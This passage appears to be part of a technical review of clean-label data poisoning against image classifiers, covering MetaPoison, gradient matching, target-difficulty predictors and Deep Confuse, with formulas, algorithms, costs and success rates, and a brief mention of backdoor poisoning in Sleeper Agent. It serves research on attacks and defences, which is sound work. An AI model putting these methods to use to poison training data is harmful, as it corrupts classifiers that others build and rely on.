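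The reviewers also asked whether MetaPoison's advantage came from differentiating through training or from using many networks. The ablation shows that the look-ahead fails without the ensemble, but it doesn't show whether the ensemble would work with a simpler objective. The comparison with feature collision doesn't answer the question either, because the version that Huang and colleagues tested doesn't average over 24 surrogates.

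### How small nudges fool the victim

The adversarial loss that the attacker minimises stays positive, which means that the surrogates still don't classify the target as the attacker wants after two poisoned training steps. Huang and colleagues tracked this loss while making poisoned frogs to get a target airplane classified as a frog, with a poison budget of 10%. Averaged over the surrogates, the loss fell from about 9 to about 4 in the first 25 crafting steps and then stayed there.

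At intervals during crafting, Huang and colleagues trained 20 victim networks from scratch on the current poisons. The victims' adversarial loss kept falling for up to 200 crafting steps, long after the surrogates' loss had levelled off.

The two losses are measured after different amounts of poisoning. Each look-ahead starts from a clean surrogate and includes only two poisoned steps. A victim trains on each poison 200 times, and the effects accumulate in its weights. Poisons too weak to change the target's label in two steps can therefore change it over a full training run.

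Huang and colleagues trained 72 victim networks (ResNet20) on each of three datasets and tracked the attacker's loss on one target image of a bird. The loss started at about the same level in all of them. In the networks trained on clean data, it rose to around 12 as they learned to recognise birds. When 5% of the training images were poisons, it fell to about −6, and nearly every victim labelled the bird a dog. With 0.5% poisons, it stayed near zero for most of training, so the outcome varied between victims and even from one training step to the next.

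Training accuracy and accuracy on held-out images followed the same course on all three datasets. The loss during crafting is a poor guide to how well the poisons will work, so the attacker has to train some victim networks to find out.

Much of the remaining uncertainty comes from the victim's training. Huang and colleagues made six sets of 500 poisoned dog images for the same target bird, changing only the random seed, and trained 300 victims on each set. The six distributions of adversarial loss were almost identical and centred near zero, so about half the victims in each group labelled the bird a dog.

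### Results with matching victims

In the following tests, the victim used the same architecture and training settings as the surrogates. The later discussion of transfer covers changed settings, other architectures and Google's commercial training service.

**Fine-tuning.** Huang and colleagues first repeated Shafahi and colleagues' experiment on fine-tuning a pretrained CIFAR-10 network. To match the older attack, feature collision, they switched off MetaPoison's recolouring and blended the target image into each poison at 30% opacity. MetaPoison reached 100% success with about 25 poisons, or 0.05% of the dataset, far fewer than feature collision needed. It also had some success without the blending, while feature collision failed.

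In a successful attack with five poisons, the target crossed to the poisons' side of the decision boundary after fine-tuning, even though the poisons' features lay well away from the target's and outside the cluster formed by the target's class. The poisons therefore did not work by collision. This could matter for defences that look for training images whose neighbours in feature space have different labels, but Huang and colleagues didn't test any.

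**Training from scratch.** These experiments paired dog poisons with bird targets and frog poisons with airplane targets. With ten targets per pair and six victims per target, as before, each setting had 60 victims. The surrogates and victims were a small six-layer convolutional network, VGG13 (an older 13-layer design) or ResNet20. With a poison budget of 1%, success ranged from 40% to 90% across the architectures and pairs.

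The success rate dropped most steeply between budgets of 1% and 0.1%, but some attacks worked at 0.01%, which is five images. Even a single poisoned dog image occasionally made a ResNet20 misclassify the target image. Accuracy on other images hardly changed, except at a budget of 10%, which covers every image in the poisoned class.

The 60 victims in each setting provide less evidence than 60 independent trials would, because they share ten targets and some targets are much easier than others. Huang and colleagues checked whether the two pairs were typical by running a smaller test on every pair of classes, using a tenth of the dataset. The attack could succeed for every pair, and the two main pairs were about average. Trucks were the hardest targets and frogs the easiest.

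The victims were also fairly weak classifiers. They were trained without data augmentation, the routine practice of randomly cropping and flipping training images, and the ResNet20 victims reached only about 80% accuracy on held-out images. In a separate test in *MetaPoison*, augmentation lowered the attack's success somewhat.

MetaPoison succeeded less often in a later rerun. *Witches' Brew*, which introduced a rival method, used the original MetaPoison code with larger networks, augmentation in the victim's training, and ten random combinations of target and classes. Even with a pixel bound of 16, twice the original, MetaPoison succeeded in 35% of attempts on a six-layer network and 42.5% on ResNet-18, with standard errors of 11 and 8 points. The rerun apparently left out the recolouring, and according to the paper, MetaPoison's settings had been tuned for a bound of 8 with recolouring.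 The lower rates are probably closer to what an attacker could expect against a normally trained network, but careful tuning might raise them.

**Larger images.** The only test on larger images used Dogfish, a set of about 2,000 ImageNet photographs of dogs and fish. For each of ten target fish, one poisoned dog photograph was enough to change the predicted label, and accuracy stayed at 82%. But the victim retrained only the last layer of a pretrained network, a setting in which feature collision had also succeeded every time. The result is therefore little evidence that the attack works when a network is trained from scratch on large images.

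### Planting part of a larger set

An attacker who puts poisons on the web can't be sure that a dataset's collectors will pick up all of them, and losing some could ruin the attack if the poisons worked only as a complete set. To test this, Huang and colleagues poisoned all 5,000 dog photographs in the training set but gave the victims only 500 of the poisoned versions. They compared these with the sets of 500 described above, which they had made from the same 500 photographs for the same target bird.

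The 500 poisons taken from the larger set worked better than the 500 made on their own, with the adversarial loss more often negative over 300 victims for each of six sets. Much of each poison's effect evidently does not depend on the others. Huang and colleagues suggest, as a possible explanation, that having more pixels to adjust makes the optimisation easier, just as very large networks are often easier to train.

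MetaPoison also used this method in its main experiments, taking subsets of different sizes from a common set of 5,000 poisons. So for the success rates at a 1% budget, the attacker optimised ten times as many poisons as they planted. The attack stays within the budget because the victim trains on only 500 altered images, but the attacker needs many more suitable photographs to start with.

They also need the rest of the training data, because every look-ahead includes clean images. One of the NeurIPS reviewers called this unrealistic and asked how the attack would perform if the attacker knew only part of the dataset. The assumption is fair for CIFAR-10, which anyone can download, but less so for a company's private collection.

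### Other goals

An attacker can use MetaPoison for any goal they can write as a loss on the trained network, whereas feature collision can only give the target the same label as the poisons. Huang and colleagues tried several such goals.

MetaPoison uses the term self-concealment for an attack in which the poisons come from the target's own class and push the target out of it. For example, someone might submit altered photographs of themselves to a face-recognition system so that it later fails to identify them. The adversarial loss becomes −log(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that the trained network gives to the correct label, so lowering the loss lowers *p*. With a budget of 10%, the attack succeeded in 100% of attempts for a bird and 95% for an airplane.

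These rates are higher than those for ordinary targeted attacks partly because the task is easier. Any wrong label counts as success, and at a 10% budget every training image of the target's class is altered. The second condition could arise in practice, since a person may well supply every photograph that a system has of them. The bigger obstacle is that the target must be a fixed image, whereas a real face-recognition system takes a new picture each time, as a NeurIPS reviewer pointed out.

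Poisons can also come from many classes. In a dataset with 1,000 equal classes, one class makes up only 0.1% of the images, which may not be enough for an attack. Huang and colleagues therefore poisoned 500 images in each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, 10% of the dataset, and tried to give a target bird each of the nine wrong labels. On average, 40–50% of the 60 victim networks gave the bird the chosen label. This shows that poisoned truck images can help make a network label a bird as a frog, which feature collision cannot do.

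The method was much less effective at degrading accuracy. The attacker replaced the single target with random batches of held-out images and tried to make the network misclassify all of them. With budgets of 1% and 5%, the error rate rose by only a few percentage points. Attacks on five chosen images at once did better, with success rates above 10%.

Huang and colleagues suggest that with many targets, the same poisons have to meet too many constraints. The short look-ahead may be another reason, but the 14-point drop described earlier doesn't show whether it is, because that attack had looser limits in addition to using a gradient through the whole training run.

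### What it costs

Making 500 poisons in 60 crafting steps took about six GPU-hours. Huang and colleagues don't say which network they used for this figure, but their default was the small six-layer one. Zheng and Li later timed MetaPoison on their own hardware at 25.4 seconds per surrogate per crafting step for the six-layer network and 95.4 seconds for ResNet20. With 24 surrogates and 60 steps, that comes to about 10 hours for the six-layer network and 38 hours for ResNet20.

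*Witches' Brew* estimates MetaPoison's computation in epochs of ordinary training. Each crafting step takes two look-ahead passes and one clean pass per surrogate, and the paper doubles the total to account for differentiating through the look-ahead. With 24 surrogates and 60 steps, this gives 3 × 2 × 60 × 24 = 8,640 epochs. Training the surrogates to their staggered starting points adds 276 more (the paper gives 253, an addition error). The total is about 8,900 epochs, enough to train about 45 victims for 200 epochs each.

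That is practical on CIFAR-10, but the compute required grows with the dataset because the attacker has to keep training the surrogates on all of it. *Witches' Brew* estimates that a MetaPoison attack on a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, which has more than a million images, would take over 500 GPU-days.

### A first-order version

Zheng and Li reduced the cost by avoiding second derivatives. MetaPoison needs them because the look-ahead already contains a gradient, the one that updates the weights, and the attacker then differentiates through it. Zheng and Li start from the weight change that the attacker would like to see:

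$$u = -\alpha \nabla_\theta A(\theta)$$

A small step *u* lowers the adversarial loss directly. The attacker can't change the victim's weights, but they can choose poisons that make ordinary training more likely to move the weights that way. So they compute the gradient of the training loss with respect to the poison pixels twice, once at the current weights and once after adding *u*, and subtract:

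$$g = \nabla_\delta L(\theta + u, \delta) - \nabla_\delta L(\theta, \delta)$$

Moving the pixels against *g* lowers the training loss at the weights the attacker wants, relative to the loss at the current weights. This makes training more likely to move towards the weights the attacker wants.

Zheng and Li's attack is closely related to MetaPoison. For a small *u*, the difference *g* is approximately *M*ᵀ*u* = −α*M*ᵀ∇*A*, where *M* is the mixed derivative from the previous section. Differentiating through a single training step gives the same expression, but with ∇*A* evaluated after the step instead of before it. The attack is therefore, in effect, a one-step look-ahead that replaces the second derivative with a difference between two ordinary gradients.

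The saving is larger for the deeper networks. The times below are for one surrogate and one crafting step with 500 poisons.

| Network | MetaPoison | Zheng and Li |
|---|---|---|
| Six-layer convolutional network | 25.4 s | 16.0 s |
| VGG-13 | 71.7 s | 36.4 s |
| ResNet-20 | 95.4 s | 48.1 s |

Zheng and Li also used eight surrogates instead of 24, which cuts the computation in each crafting step by another factor of three. They attacked three target images on each of three architectures and trained ten victims per image. When the victim had the same architecture as the surrogates, 88 of 90 attacks (97.8%) succeeded with a 1% budget.

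This seems to contradict the finding that one step is too few. It also casts doubt on other parts of MetaPoison's design, since the published algorithm trains its surrogates on the poisoned data and never re-initialises them. But Zheng and Li blended a 10% copy of the target into every poison before optimising it. The blending alone can change a pixel value by up to 25, three times the usual bound of 8, and they allowed a further change of 8 or 16. Some of the success may come from the faint picture of the target in each poison.

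They say their success rates are comparable to MetaPoison's, but they don't report both methods under the same limits. The timings are good evidence that the first-order gradient takes less computation, but it's unclear how well it works within the ordinary pixel bound. The attacker still has to train several surrogates throughout crafting, whereas gradient matching uses a single network with fixed weights.

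## Gradient matching: one frozen surrogate in place of the look-ahead

*Witches' Brew* introduced gradient matching, which needs no look-ahead. Training on the target image under the wrong label would move the victim's weights towards the wrong answer. A clean-label attacker can't plant that mislabelled image, so they perturb correctly labelled images until training on them produces a similar gradient. The victim's ordinary training then lowers the adversarial loss as well.

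Suppose the target is a bird and the chosen label is "dog". The gradient to imitate is ∇A(θ), where *A* is the cross-entropy loss on the bird with the label "dog". Ideally, the poisons' average gradient would equal it at all the weights the victim passes through. That isn't feasible, because the size of gradients varies enormously during training, so the attacker aims only for the same direction. They minimise

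$$B(\delta, \theta) = 1 - \frac{\big\langle \nabla_\theta A(\theta),\; \sum_{i=1}^{P} \nabla_\theta L_i(\theta, \delta_i) \big\rangle}{\big\lVert \nabla_\theta A(\theta) \big\rVert \; \big\lVert \sum_{i=1}^{P} \nabla_\theta L_i(\theta, \delta_i) \big\rVert}$$

Here *P* is the number of poisons and *L*ᵢ is the training loss on poison *i*. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed, so a perfect match gives *B* = 0. Unlike feature collision, this objective uses the gradients with respect to the weights of every layer.

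### An example with two weights

Suppose a network has two weights and ∇A is (4, 3), which has length 5. An unaltered photograph of a dog has the training gradient (3, −4). The inner product is 12 − 12 = 0, so *B* = 1, and a small training step on this photograph barely changes the adversarial loss. The attacker perturbs the photograph until its gradient is (2, 0). The cosine becomes 8/(2 × 5) = 0.8 and *B* falls to 0.2. With a learning rate of 0.1, one training step on the poisoned photograph moves the weights by (−0.2, 0), which lowers the adversarial loss by about 0.2 × 4 = 0.8.

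Only the sum of the poisons' gradients has to match the target gradient. For example, if the target gradient is (4, 3), two poisons with gradients (5, 0) and (−1, 3) have cosine similarities to it of 0.8 and 0.32, but their sum is (4, 3), which matches it exactly.

The cosine also does not depend on the gradient's length. A poison with the gradient (0.04, 0.03) scores as well as one with (4, 3), but it moves the weights only a hundredth as far. This matters in practice because a network has very small gradients on images it already classifies confidently.

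The objective is closely related to a look-ahead of one step. For a small learning rate,

$$A(\theta - \alpha \nabla L) \approx A(\theta) - \alpha \langle \nabla A, \nabla L \rangle$$

so lowering the adversarial loss after one step means raising the inner product in the numerator of *B*. Zheng and Li's first-order attack follows nearly the same gradient. Since MetaPoison did poorly with a look-ahead of one step, the success of gradient matching must depend on other parts of the method too.

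### The algorithm

The attacker trains one surrogate on clean data, or downloads a trained one, and keeps its weights fixed. They choose the images to poison from the class of the chosen label and add random noise within the perturbation bound. At each of 250 optimisation steps, they shift and crop every poison at random, sometimes flip it, and compute *B* on the result. They differentiate back through these operations to the original pixels, update the pixels, and cut back any change that exceeds the bound. They run the whole procedure eight times from different random noise and keep the set of poisons with the lowest *B*. They can also average *B* over several surrogates.

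The random shifts and flips imitate the data augmentation that most victims use. *Witches' Brew* tested the effect of this and other choices on CIFAR-10, with ResNet-18 victims that augmented their data, a poison budget of 1% and a bound of 16:

| Version of the attack | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Full method with one surrogate | 91.25% |
| No augmentation while making the poisons | 32.5% |
| 50 optimisation steps instead of 250 | 40% |
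| Euclidean distance between gradients instead of the cosine | 61.25% |
| MetaPoison's score gap instead of cross-entropy | 77.5% |

Each figure averages over ten random targets with eight victims each, and the standard errors range from 6 to 12 percentage points. The difference in the last row could be due to chance, but the first three changes clearly hurt the attack. Poisons made without augmentation succeeded every time against victims that didn't augment their data, so they were effective but easily disrupted by augmentation.

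Eight surrogates without augmentation gave 78.75%. (The results table lists the victims in this test as trained without augmentation, but the paper's conclusion that augmentation can replace a large ensemble makes sense only if the victims were trained with it.) The advantage of the cosine also depends on the network, since Euclidean distance worked better in versions of ResNet-18 with less than a quarter of the usual width.

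### Does alignment at one point last through training?

*Witches' Brew* supports the method with a proposition about gradient descent. It assumes that the victim takes plain gradient steps on the whole poisoned dataset, and that ∇A never changes by more than *C* times the distance the weights move. If γ is the angle between ∇A and the training gradient ∇L, then one step gives

$$A(\theta_{k+1}) \le A(\theta_k) - \alpha \lVert \nabla A \rVert \lVert \nabla L \rVert \cos\gamma + \alpha^2 C \lVert \nabla L \rVert^2$$

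The second term on the right is the attacker's gain, and the third allows for the curvature of *A*. The gain is larger whenever

$$\alpha C < \cos\gamma \, \frac{\lVert \nabla A \rVert}{\lVert \nabla L \rVert}$$

If the angle is below 90 degrees and the learning rate is small enough, the adversarial loss falls at every step. The ratio of the two lengths is inverted in the paper's main text but correct in the appendix proof.

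The proposition also states, incorrectly, that if the cosine stays above a fixed positive number, ∇A shrinks to zero, so that the victim ends at a stationary point of the adversarial loss. For a counterexample with one weight, let *L* = θ²/2 and *A* = (θ + 1)²/2, and start at θ = 1 with a learning rate of 0.5. Both gradients stay positive, so the cosine is 1 throughout. The weight halves at each step and approaches 0, where training stops because ∇L is zero. By then *A* has fallen from 2 to 0.5, but its gradient is still 1 and its minimum is at θ = −1. The proof fails because it assumes that every step is the largest that the condition allows.

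The valid part of the proposition, that *A* falls at each step, doesn't guarantee that *A* falls far enough to change the target's label. It also requires the gradient of the whole training set to align with ∇A, but the attacker aligns only the poisons' share, and at a 1% budget 99% of the training set is clean. The attacker also aligns that share at a single set of weights, while the victim starts from random weights and passes through thousands of others. In the two-weight example, if ∇A later turned to (0, 5), the poison with gradient (2, 0) would no longer have any effect on *A*.

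Measurements suggest that some alignment survives. *Witches' Brew* tracked the cosine similarity between ∇A and the minibatch gradients while training one ResNet-18 on poisoned data and another on clean data. The cosine was positive for both networks early in training. It later turned negative for the clean network, which means that normal training was raising the adversarial loss, but it stayed positive for the poisoned one. The values were small, as expected when many minibatches contain at most one poison.

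Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *Sleeper Agent*, found that gradient matching works less well when the surrogate stays fixed. They adapted the method to a backdoor attack, with a trigger that appears only on test images, and suspected that the poisons were overfitting to a network that had seen only clean data. So they retrained the surrogate four times while making the poisons, each time on the current versions. This raised the success rate from 63% to 85% on CIFAR-10 and, with two retrainings, from 22% to 44% on ImageNet. Huang and colleagues, however, had found that MetaPoison's surrogates worked better when they trained on clean images.

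Souri and colleagues also chose to poison the images with the largest gradients, which partly makes up for the cosine ignoring gradient length. Without retraining, this choice raised success from 34% to 63%. They also tracked the poisons' gradients during the victim's training and found that alignment was much better when they used both retraining and image selection than when they used neither. These results come from backdoor attacks, so they don't show how much either change would improve an attack on one fixed image.

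Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023) raise a more basic objection in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, which is that matching gradient directions does not guarantee where retraining will end. Their method chooses the harmful weights first, then looks for poisons whose gradients cancel those of the clean data at those weights, so that training could settle there. In a test where the goal was to lower the overall accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with poisons equal to 3% of the clean training set, their method cut accuracy by 13.7 percentage points and gradient matching cut it by 6.0. However, their poisons did not have to look like ordinary images, and gradient matching was designed to attack single targets rather than overall accuracy.

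### Why it takes less computation than MetaPoison

By the previous section's count, MetaPoison takes as much computation on CIFAR-10 as about 8,900 epochs of ordinary training. Gradient matching takes about 80, roughly a hundredth as much. Half of that is the surrogate's 40 epochs of training. The other half is making the poisons. Each poison needs 4,000 passes, which is 250 steps from each of eight starting points, doubled because the attacker differentiates through a gradient. For 500 poisons that equals another 40 epochs, assuming each step covers all of them. *Witches' Brew* estimates less for making the poisons, on the order of one epoch.

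Huang and colleagues report that MetaPoison takes 5,760 passes per poison, so the two methods do a similar amount of computation on each poison. Gradient matching saves computation because it uses no clean images once the surrogate is ready, whereas MetaPoison runs all of them through every look-ahead. On ImageNet, where the attacker can download a trained surrogate, *Witches' Brew* reports making the poisons in under four GPU-hours and estimates that MetaPoison would take over 500 GPU-days.

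Leaving out the clean images also means that the attacker needn't know the victim's exact dataset. In a test of five ImageNet attacks, the surrogate trained on one random part of the data and the victim on another, which included only some of the poisons. Four of the five attacks succeeded with half the data removed, and three succeeded with 70% removed. With so few runs, these results show only that the attack can work despite such losses.

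### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

*Witches' Brew* chose its targets and classes at random, whereas MetaPoison's main experiments used two chosen pairs of classes. The victim models in *Witches' Brew* trained for 40 epochs with augmentation and reached about 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10. In the main comparison, with a 1% budget and a bound of 16, gradient matching succeeded in 90% of attempts on ResNet-18, against 42.5% for the rerun of MetaPoison. The feature-collision objective, used in the same framework, succeeded in 1.25%. At the usual bound of 8, gradient matching succeeded in 45% of 100 trials on the shared benchmark.

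Accuracy on other images fell by only about 0.1 percentage points. The attack works less well on several targets at once. With the budget still at 1%, the success rate fell to 65% for two targets and 36% for four. Giving four targets a 4% budget, or 1% for each, raised the rate to only 65%, so having fewer poisons per target doesn't seem to explain the whole drop.

The ImageNet experiments were the first targeted poisoning of networks trained from scratch on the full dataset. In one example, poisoned photographs of Labrador retrievers made a newly trained ResNet-18 classify an otter as a Labrador, with a budget of 0.1% and a bound of 8. The paper states a success rate for this bound at half that budget, 0.05%, where the attack fooled a ResNet-18 in 80% of cases. But the experimenters used only ten targets with one victim each, so the attack succeeded eight times out of ten, which is compatible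 with a true rate anywhere between about 45% and 97%.

The attacker also has to alter a large share of one class, even with these tiny budgets. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so a 0.1% budget is roughly a whole class. All the poisons come from the class of the chosen label, so the attacker in the Labrador example had to alter nearly every picture of a Labrador. At 0.05% they still had to alter about half the class, compared with 10% for a 1% budget on CIFAR-10.

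### Why some targets are much harder than others

Gradient matching remains a standard attack on networks trained from scratch. In *Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion*, Souri, Bansal and colleagues (2024) called gradient alignment the "current gold standard" for clean-label poisoning and improved on it by generating better base images to perturb. Han and colleagues used it in 2026 to test a defence.

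*Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, in a version revised in September 2026, measured how much the attack's success varies between targets. The researchers ran gradient matching against the first 100 airplanes in the CIFAR-10 test set, trying each of the nine wrong labels for each airplane. Each of the 900 attacks had a 1% budget and was tested on eight victims. Mean success was 78.94%. In 58.67% of the attacks, every victim gave the chosen label, while 17.44% of the attacks succeeded less than 40% of the time. An attacker therefore usually faces a target that is either easy or quite difficult, rather than an average one.

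**Ergodic prediction accuracy.** The paper's first predictor of difficulty is how reliably clean networks classify the target during training. Training *M* networks from different random weights for *N* epochs, and checking the answer after each epoch, gives

$$\text{EPA} = \frac{1}{MN} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[f_{m,n}(x_t) = y_t\big]$$

The EPA of a target *x*ₜ is the share of checks, one per network per epoch, in which the network gave the target its correct label *y*ₜ. On CIFAR-10, the researchers used 100 networks and 40 epochs, or 4,000 checks per image. They expected images with a high EPA to be hard to poison, because an image that nearly every network learns early and never forgets probably lies far from any decision boundary.

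The prediction holds at the extremes. Average success was 47.28% for the 50 airplanes with the highest EPA and 93.83% for the 50 with the lowest. Some successes in the second group needed no poison, because clean networks often misclassify those images. But each victim network assigns an image only one label, and the attack has nine possible target labels, so these misclassifications can explain at most 11 percentage points of the 93.83%.

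Between the extremes, EPA predicts success only weakly. Over 200 randomly chosen airplanes, its correlation with the success of gradient matching was only −0.144, so it explained about 2% of the variation. For another attack, Bullseye Polytope, which places the target at the centre of the poisons in feature space, the correlation was −0.511. A version of EPA that uses the most frequent prediction in place of the correct label predicted success slightly less well for both attacks.

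EPA distinguished easier targets from harder ones when a finished network's confidence did not. In attacks meant to make networks classify airplanes as birds, one group of targets had an average EPA of 0.996 and another 0.925. Clean networks ended training almost certain of the correct label in both groups, yet the attack succeeded in 47% of attempts on the first group and 91% on the second.

The pattern did not hold on TinyImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes and 500 training images per class. For one of the two labels tested, gradient matching succeeded in 66% of attempts on targets with high EPA and 25% on those with low EPA. The researchers attribute this to underfitting, which makes predictions erratic during training, but they didn't test that explanation.

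EPA mattered more when the poison budget was small. With dogs as targets and a 1% budget, the attack succeeded in over 96% of attempts whether EPA was high or low. At 0.1%, it succeeded in 26% of attempts when EPA was high and 66% when it was low. For the hardest cases, ten targets with high EPA, increasing the budget from 1% to 5%, which is half of the poisoned class, raised the success rate only from 64% to 73%.

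The paper argues that researchers should report success on the hardest targets, as the worst case. That is a reasonable test of an attack's power, but the worst case for a defender is an attacker who can choose among many targets and picks an easy one.

**Poisoning distance.** EPA doesn't take account of which wrong label the attacker wants. The second predictor does. Starting from the weights θ_c of a clean network, it is the smallest single step down the adversarial gradient that gives the target the chosen label *y*_p:

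$$d = \min\big\{\eta > 0 : f\big(x_t;\, \theta_c - \eta \nabla A(\theta_c)\big) = y_p\big\}$$

This measure suits gradient matching because the poisons are designed to match the same gradient. Computing it requires only a trained network and takes 1.3 seconds for all nine wrong labels.

To test it, the researchers compared the easiest and hardest wrong label for each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, leaving out cases where a clean network already gave the chosen label. The hardest label had the greater average distance in every class except cats and horses, but the distances for the two labels overlap heavily. For airplanes, the average distance was 0.119 for the hardest label and 0.105 for the easiest, with standard deviations of 0.042 and 0.030. The measure is therefore much better at ranking labels on average than at predicting the result of a single attack.

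**The budget lower bound.** The third predictor estimates how many poisons an attack needs, using a result from Lu and colleagues. Training can settle at a given set of weights only if the poisons' gradients cancel those of the clean images there. Cross-entropy limits how strongly any one example can pull in the required direction, so a few poisons can't cancel a large clean gradient. If θ_p stands for the weights after the step of length *d*, *g* for the average clean gradient at those weights, and *c* for the number of classes, the poison budget must be at least

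$$\tau = \max\left\{ \frac{\langle \theta_p, g \rangle}{W\big((c-1)/e\big)},\; 0 \right\}$$

where *W* is Lambert's function, the inverse of *x*eˣ. The 2026 paper misprints the argument of *W* as *c* − 1/*e*. For ten classes, calculating with the misprint would make every bound about 36% too low, but would not change their order.

This bound also ranked the easiest and hardest labels correctly in eight of the ten classes, with dogs and horses as the exceptions. It is less useful as an actual minimum budget, because the averages ranged from 0.04% to 0.34%, well below the 1% that the attacks used, and for neural networks the condition is necessary but not sufficient. The bound also applies only to the weights θ_p. Real poisons can lead the victim to other weights that misclassify the target, and reaching those weights may take fewer poisons than the bound suggests.

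## Deep Confuse: a noise generator trained against an imaginary classifier

An attacker who can perturb every training image is much more powerful than one limited to 1% of them, because the victim has no clean images to learn from. This attacker usually owns the data. Feng, Cai and Zhou (2019), in *Learning to Confuse*, give the example of an organisation that releases data for academic research but does not want anyone to train a useful classifier on it. Their method, Deep Confuse, adds bounded noise to every image, without changing the labels, to make the victim as inaccurate as possible on clean test images.

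Feng and colleagues train a second network, the generator, to produce the noise, and adjust only its weights. Adjusting every pixel of the CIFAR-10 training set separately would mean choosing 153.6 million numbers.

### The generator and its problem

The generator is an encoder-decoder network. Its first half compresses an image into a small set of features, and its second half expands them into a noise pattern the size of the image. If *h*(*x*) is the raw output for image *x* and ξ stands for the generator's weights, the noise is

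$$g_\xi(x) = \epsilon \tanh\big(h_\xi(x)\big)$$

Tanh turns any number into one between −1 and 1, so multiplying its output by ε keeps the noise within the bound whatever the generator's weights are. With ε = 8, a raw output of 0.5 changes a pixel by 3.7, and one of 5 changes it by just under 8. The attacker therefore never has to cut changes back to the bound, which MetaPoison and gradient matching require.

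The generator's weights take the place of the pixel changes in the outer problem:

$$\max_{\xi} \sum_{(x,y)} L\big(f_{\theta^*(\xi)}(x),\, y\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^*(\xi) = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{(x,y)} L\big(f_\theta(x + g_\xi(x)),\, y\big)$$

Here *f* is the surrogate, which Feng and colleagues call an imaginary victim classifier, and *y* is the correct label. Both sums run over the training set. The inner problem trains the classifier on the perturbed images, and the outer problem measures its loss on the same images without the noise.

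A trained generator can also perturb new images in a single pass. In their reply to the NeurIPS reviewers, Feng and colleagues suggest that a camera company could perturb photographs as it sends them. They did not examine how well the generator works on new images, as Liu, Wang and Gao (2024) point out in *Game-Theoretic Unlearnable Example Generator*. Liu and colleagues designed their own generator to work on new images and found that it still did so after training on a fairly small part of the dataset.

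### Why the two networks cannot simply take turns

Feng and colleagues report that neither network converges under the obvious training scheme, which alternates between the two. In each round, the classifier takes a step that lowers its loss on perturbed images, then the generator takes a step that raises the classifier's loss on clean ones.

The paper doesn't analyse the failure, but the max-min problem suggests a possible reason, because it pairs each generator with a classifier trained from start to finish on that generator's noise. If the generator changes after every step, the classifier's weights reflect a long series of different generators, so its loss is weak evidence about the current one.

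Feng and colleagues borrowed a remedy from reinforcement learning, where researchers stabilise training by keeping a separate copy of a network fixed for a while. They separate the two updates and repeat the following trial 500 times:

1. The attacker gives the classifier new random weights.
2. They train it on perturbed images without changing the generator, and record the weights and the minibatch at every step.
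3. They return to the start of the record. From each set of recorded weights, they take one training step on the recorded minibatch, using noise from the current generator. This is the pseudo-update.
4. They compute the loss of the resulting weights on clean images and adjust the generator to raise it.
5. They discard the pseudo-update and continue from the next recorded weights.

In symbols, with θᵢ for the recorded weights at step *i*, the replay computes

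$$\theta' = \theta_i - \alpha \nabla_\theta L\big(f_{\theta_i}(x_i + g_\xi(x_i)),\, y_i\big), \qquad \xi \leftarrow \xi + \alpha_g \nabla_\xi L\big(f_{\theta'}(x),\, y\big)$$

where α and α_g are the learning rates of the classifier and the generator. The plus sign in the second formula makes the loss rise. The pseudo-update is essential because the clean images in the outer loss contain no noise. The generator can affect that loss only by changing the classifier's weights, so without a training step in between, the gradient with respect to ξ would be zero.

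Recording every step takes a lot of memory. The CIFAR-10 classifier has roughly 390,000 weights, so one epoch of 782 steps would fill about 1.2 gigabytes. A second version of the algorithm avoids storing the weights from every step by copying the generator at the start of each trial. The original stays fixed and supplies the noise for the classifier's training. At each step, the attacker performs the pseudo-update from the classifier's current weights and adjusts the copy, which replaces the original at the end of the trial. The result is the same because the classifier follows the same path and the generator's updates come in the same order.

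The method is still slow because each of the 500 trials trains a new classifier. According to the *DeepConfuse* code page, training on CIFAR-10 takes five to seven days on one GPU.

### A look-ahead of one step

The pseudo-update is MetaPoison's look-ahead cut down to a single step. Unlike full unrolling, it treats the recorded weights θᵢ as constants, although earlier noise helped to produce them, so it drops everything except the newest contribution:

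$$\nabla_\xi L_{\text{clean}}(\theta') = -\alpha\, M_i^{\top}\, \nabla_\theta L_{\text{clean}}(\theta')$$

*M*ᵢ is the mixed derivative from the earlier discussion of unrolling, taken with respect to the generator's weights instead of the pixels. As with gradient matching, a one-step look-ahead depends mainly on the angle between two gradients. To raise the clean loss, the generator must make the gradient on noisy images point against the gradient on clean ones. Unlike gradient matching, Deep Confuse repeats this calculation at every step of the classifier's training and over hundreds of fresh starts.

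Huang and colleagues found that one step was too few for MetaPoison, where most of the victim's training images are clean. Deep Confuse's task is easier for several reasons. The victim trains only on perturbed images, so no clean images counteract the noise's effect on the weights. The recorded classifiers have also trained on the noise, so each look-ahead starts from weights like those the victim will have, whereas MetaPoison's surrogates train on clean data. The noise is also very easy to learn. In *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found that even a linear model could sort Deep Confuse's perturbations by class without error. A network can learn such a simple pattern early in training, so it matters less that a short look-ahead misses slower changes.

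Perturbing everything doesn't remove the bias, though. Suppose the earlier example with two weights has only the poison *z* and no clean data point. Training now takes both weights all the way to *z*, so the exact derivative of *A* = *w*₁ − 2*w*₂ is 1 − 2 = −1. After one step, the derivatives of the two weights are 0.1 and 0.01, which gives an estimate of 0.1 − 0.02 = +0.08, still the wrong sign. But perturbing everything gives the attacker more influence. With 99 clean points for each poison, a change in *z* would move the trained weights only a hundredth as far. With that much influence, the attacker can do a lot of damage without finding the best direction.

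Feng and colleagues did not compare look-aheads of different lengths, so the only evidence for using one step is the attack's results. There is some indirect evidence that following the classifier's path helps. In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*, Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) found that an accuracy-degrading version of gradient matching left a ResNet-18 with 53.67% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while Deep Confuse left it with 31.10%. The two attacks also differ in other ways, which may account for some of the gap.

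### Results when the victim has the same architecture

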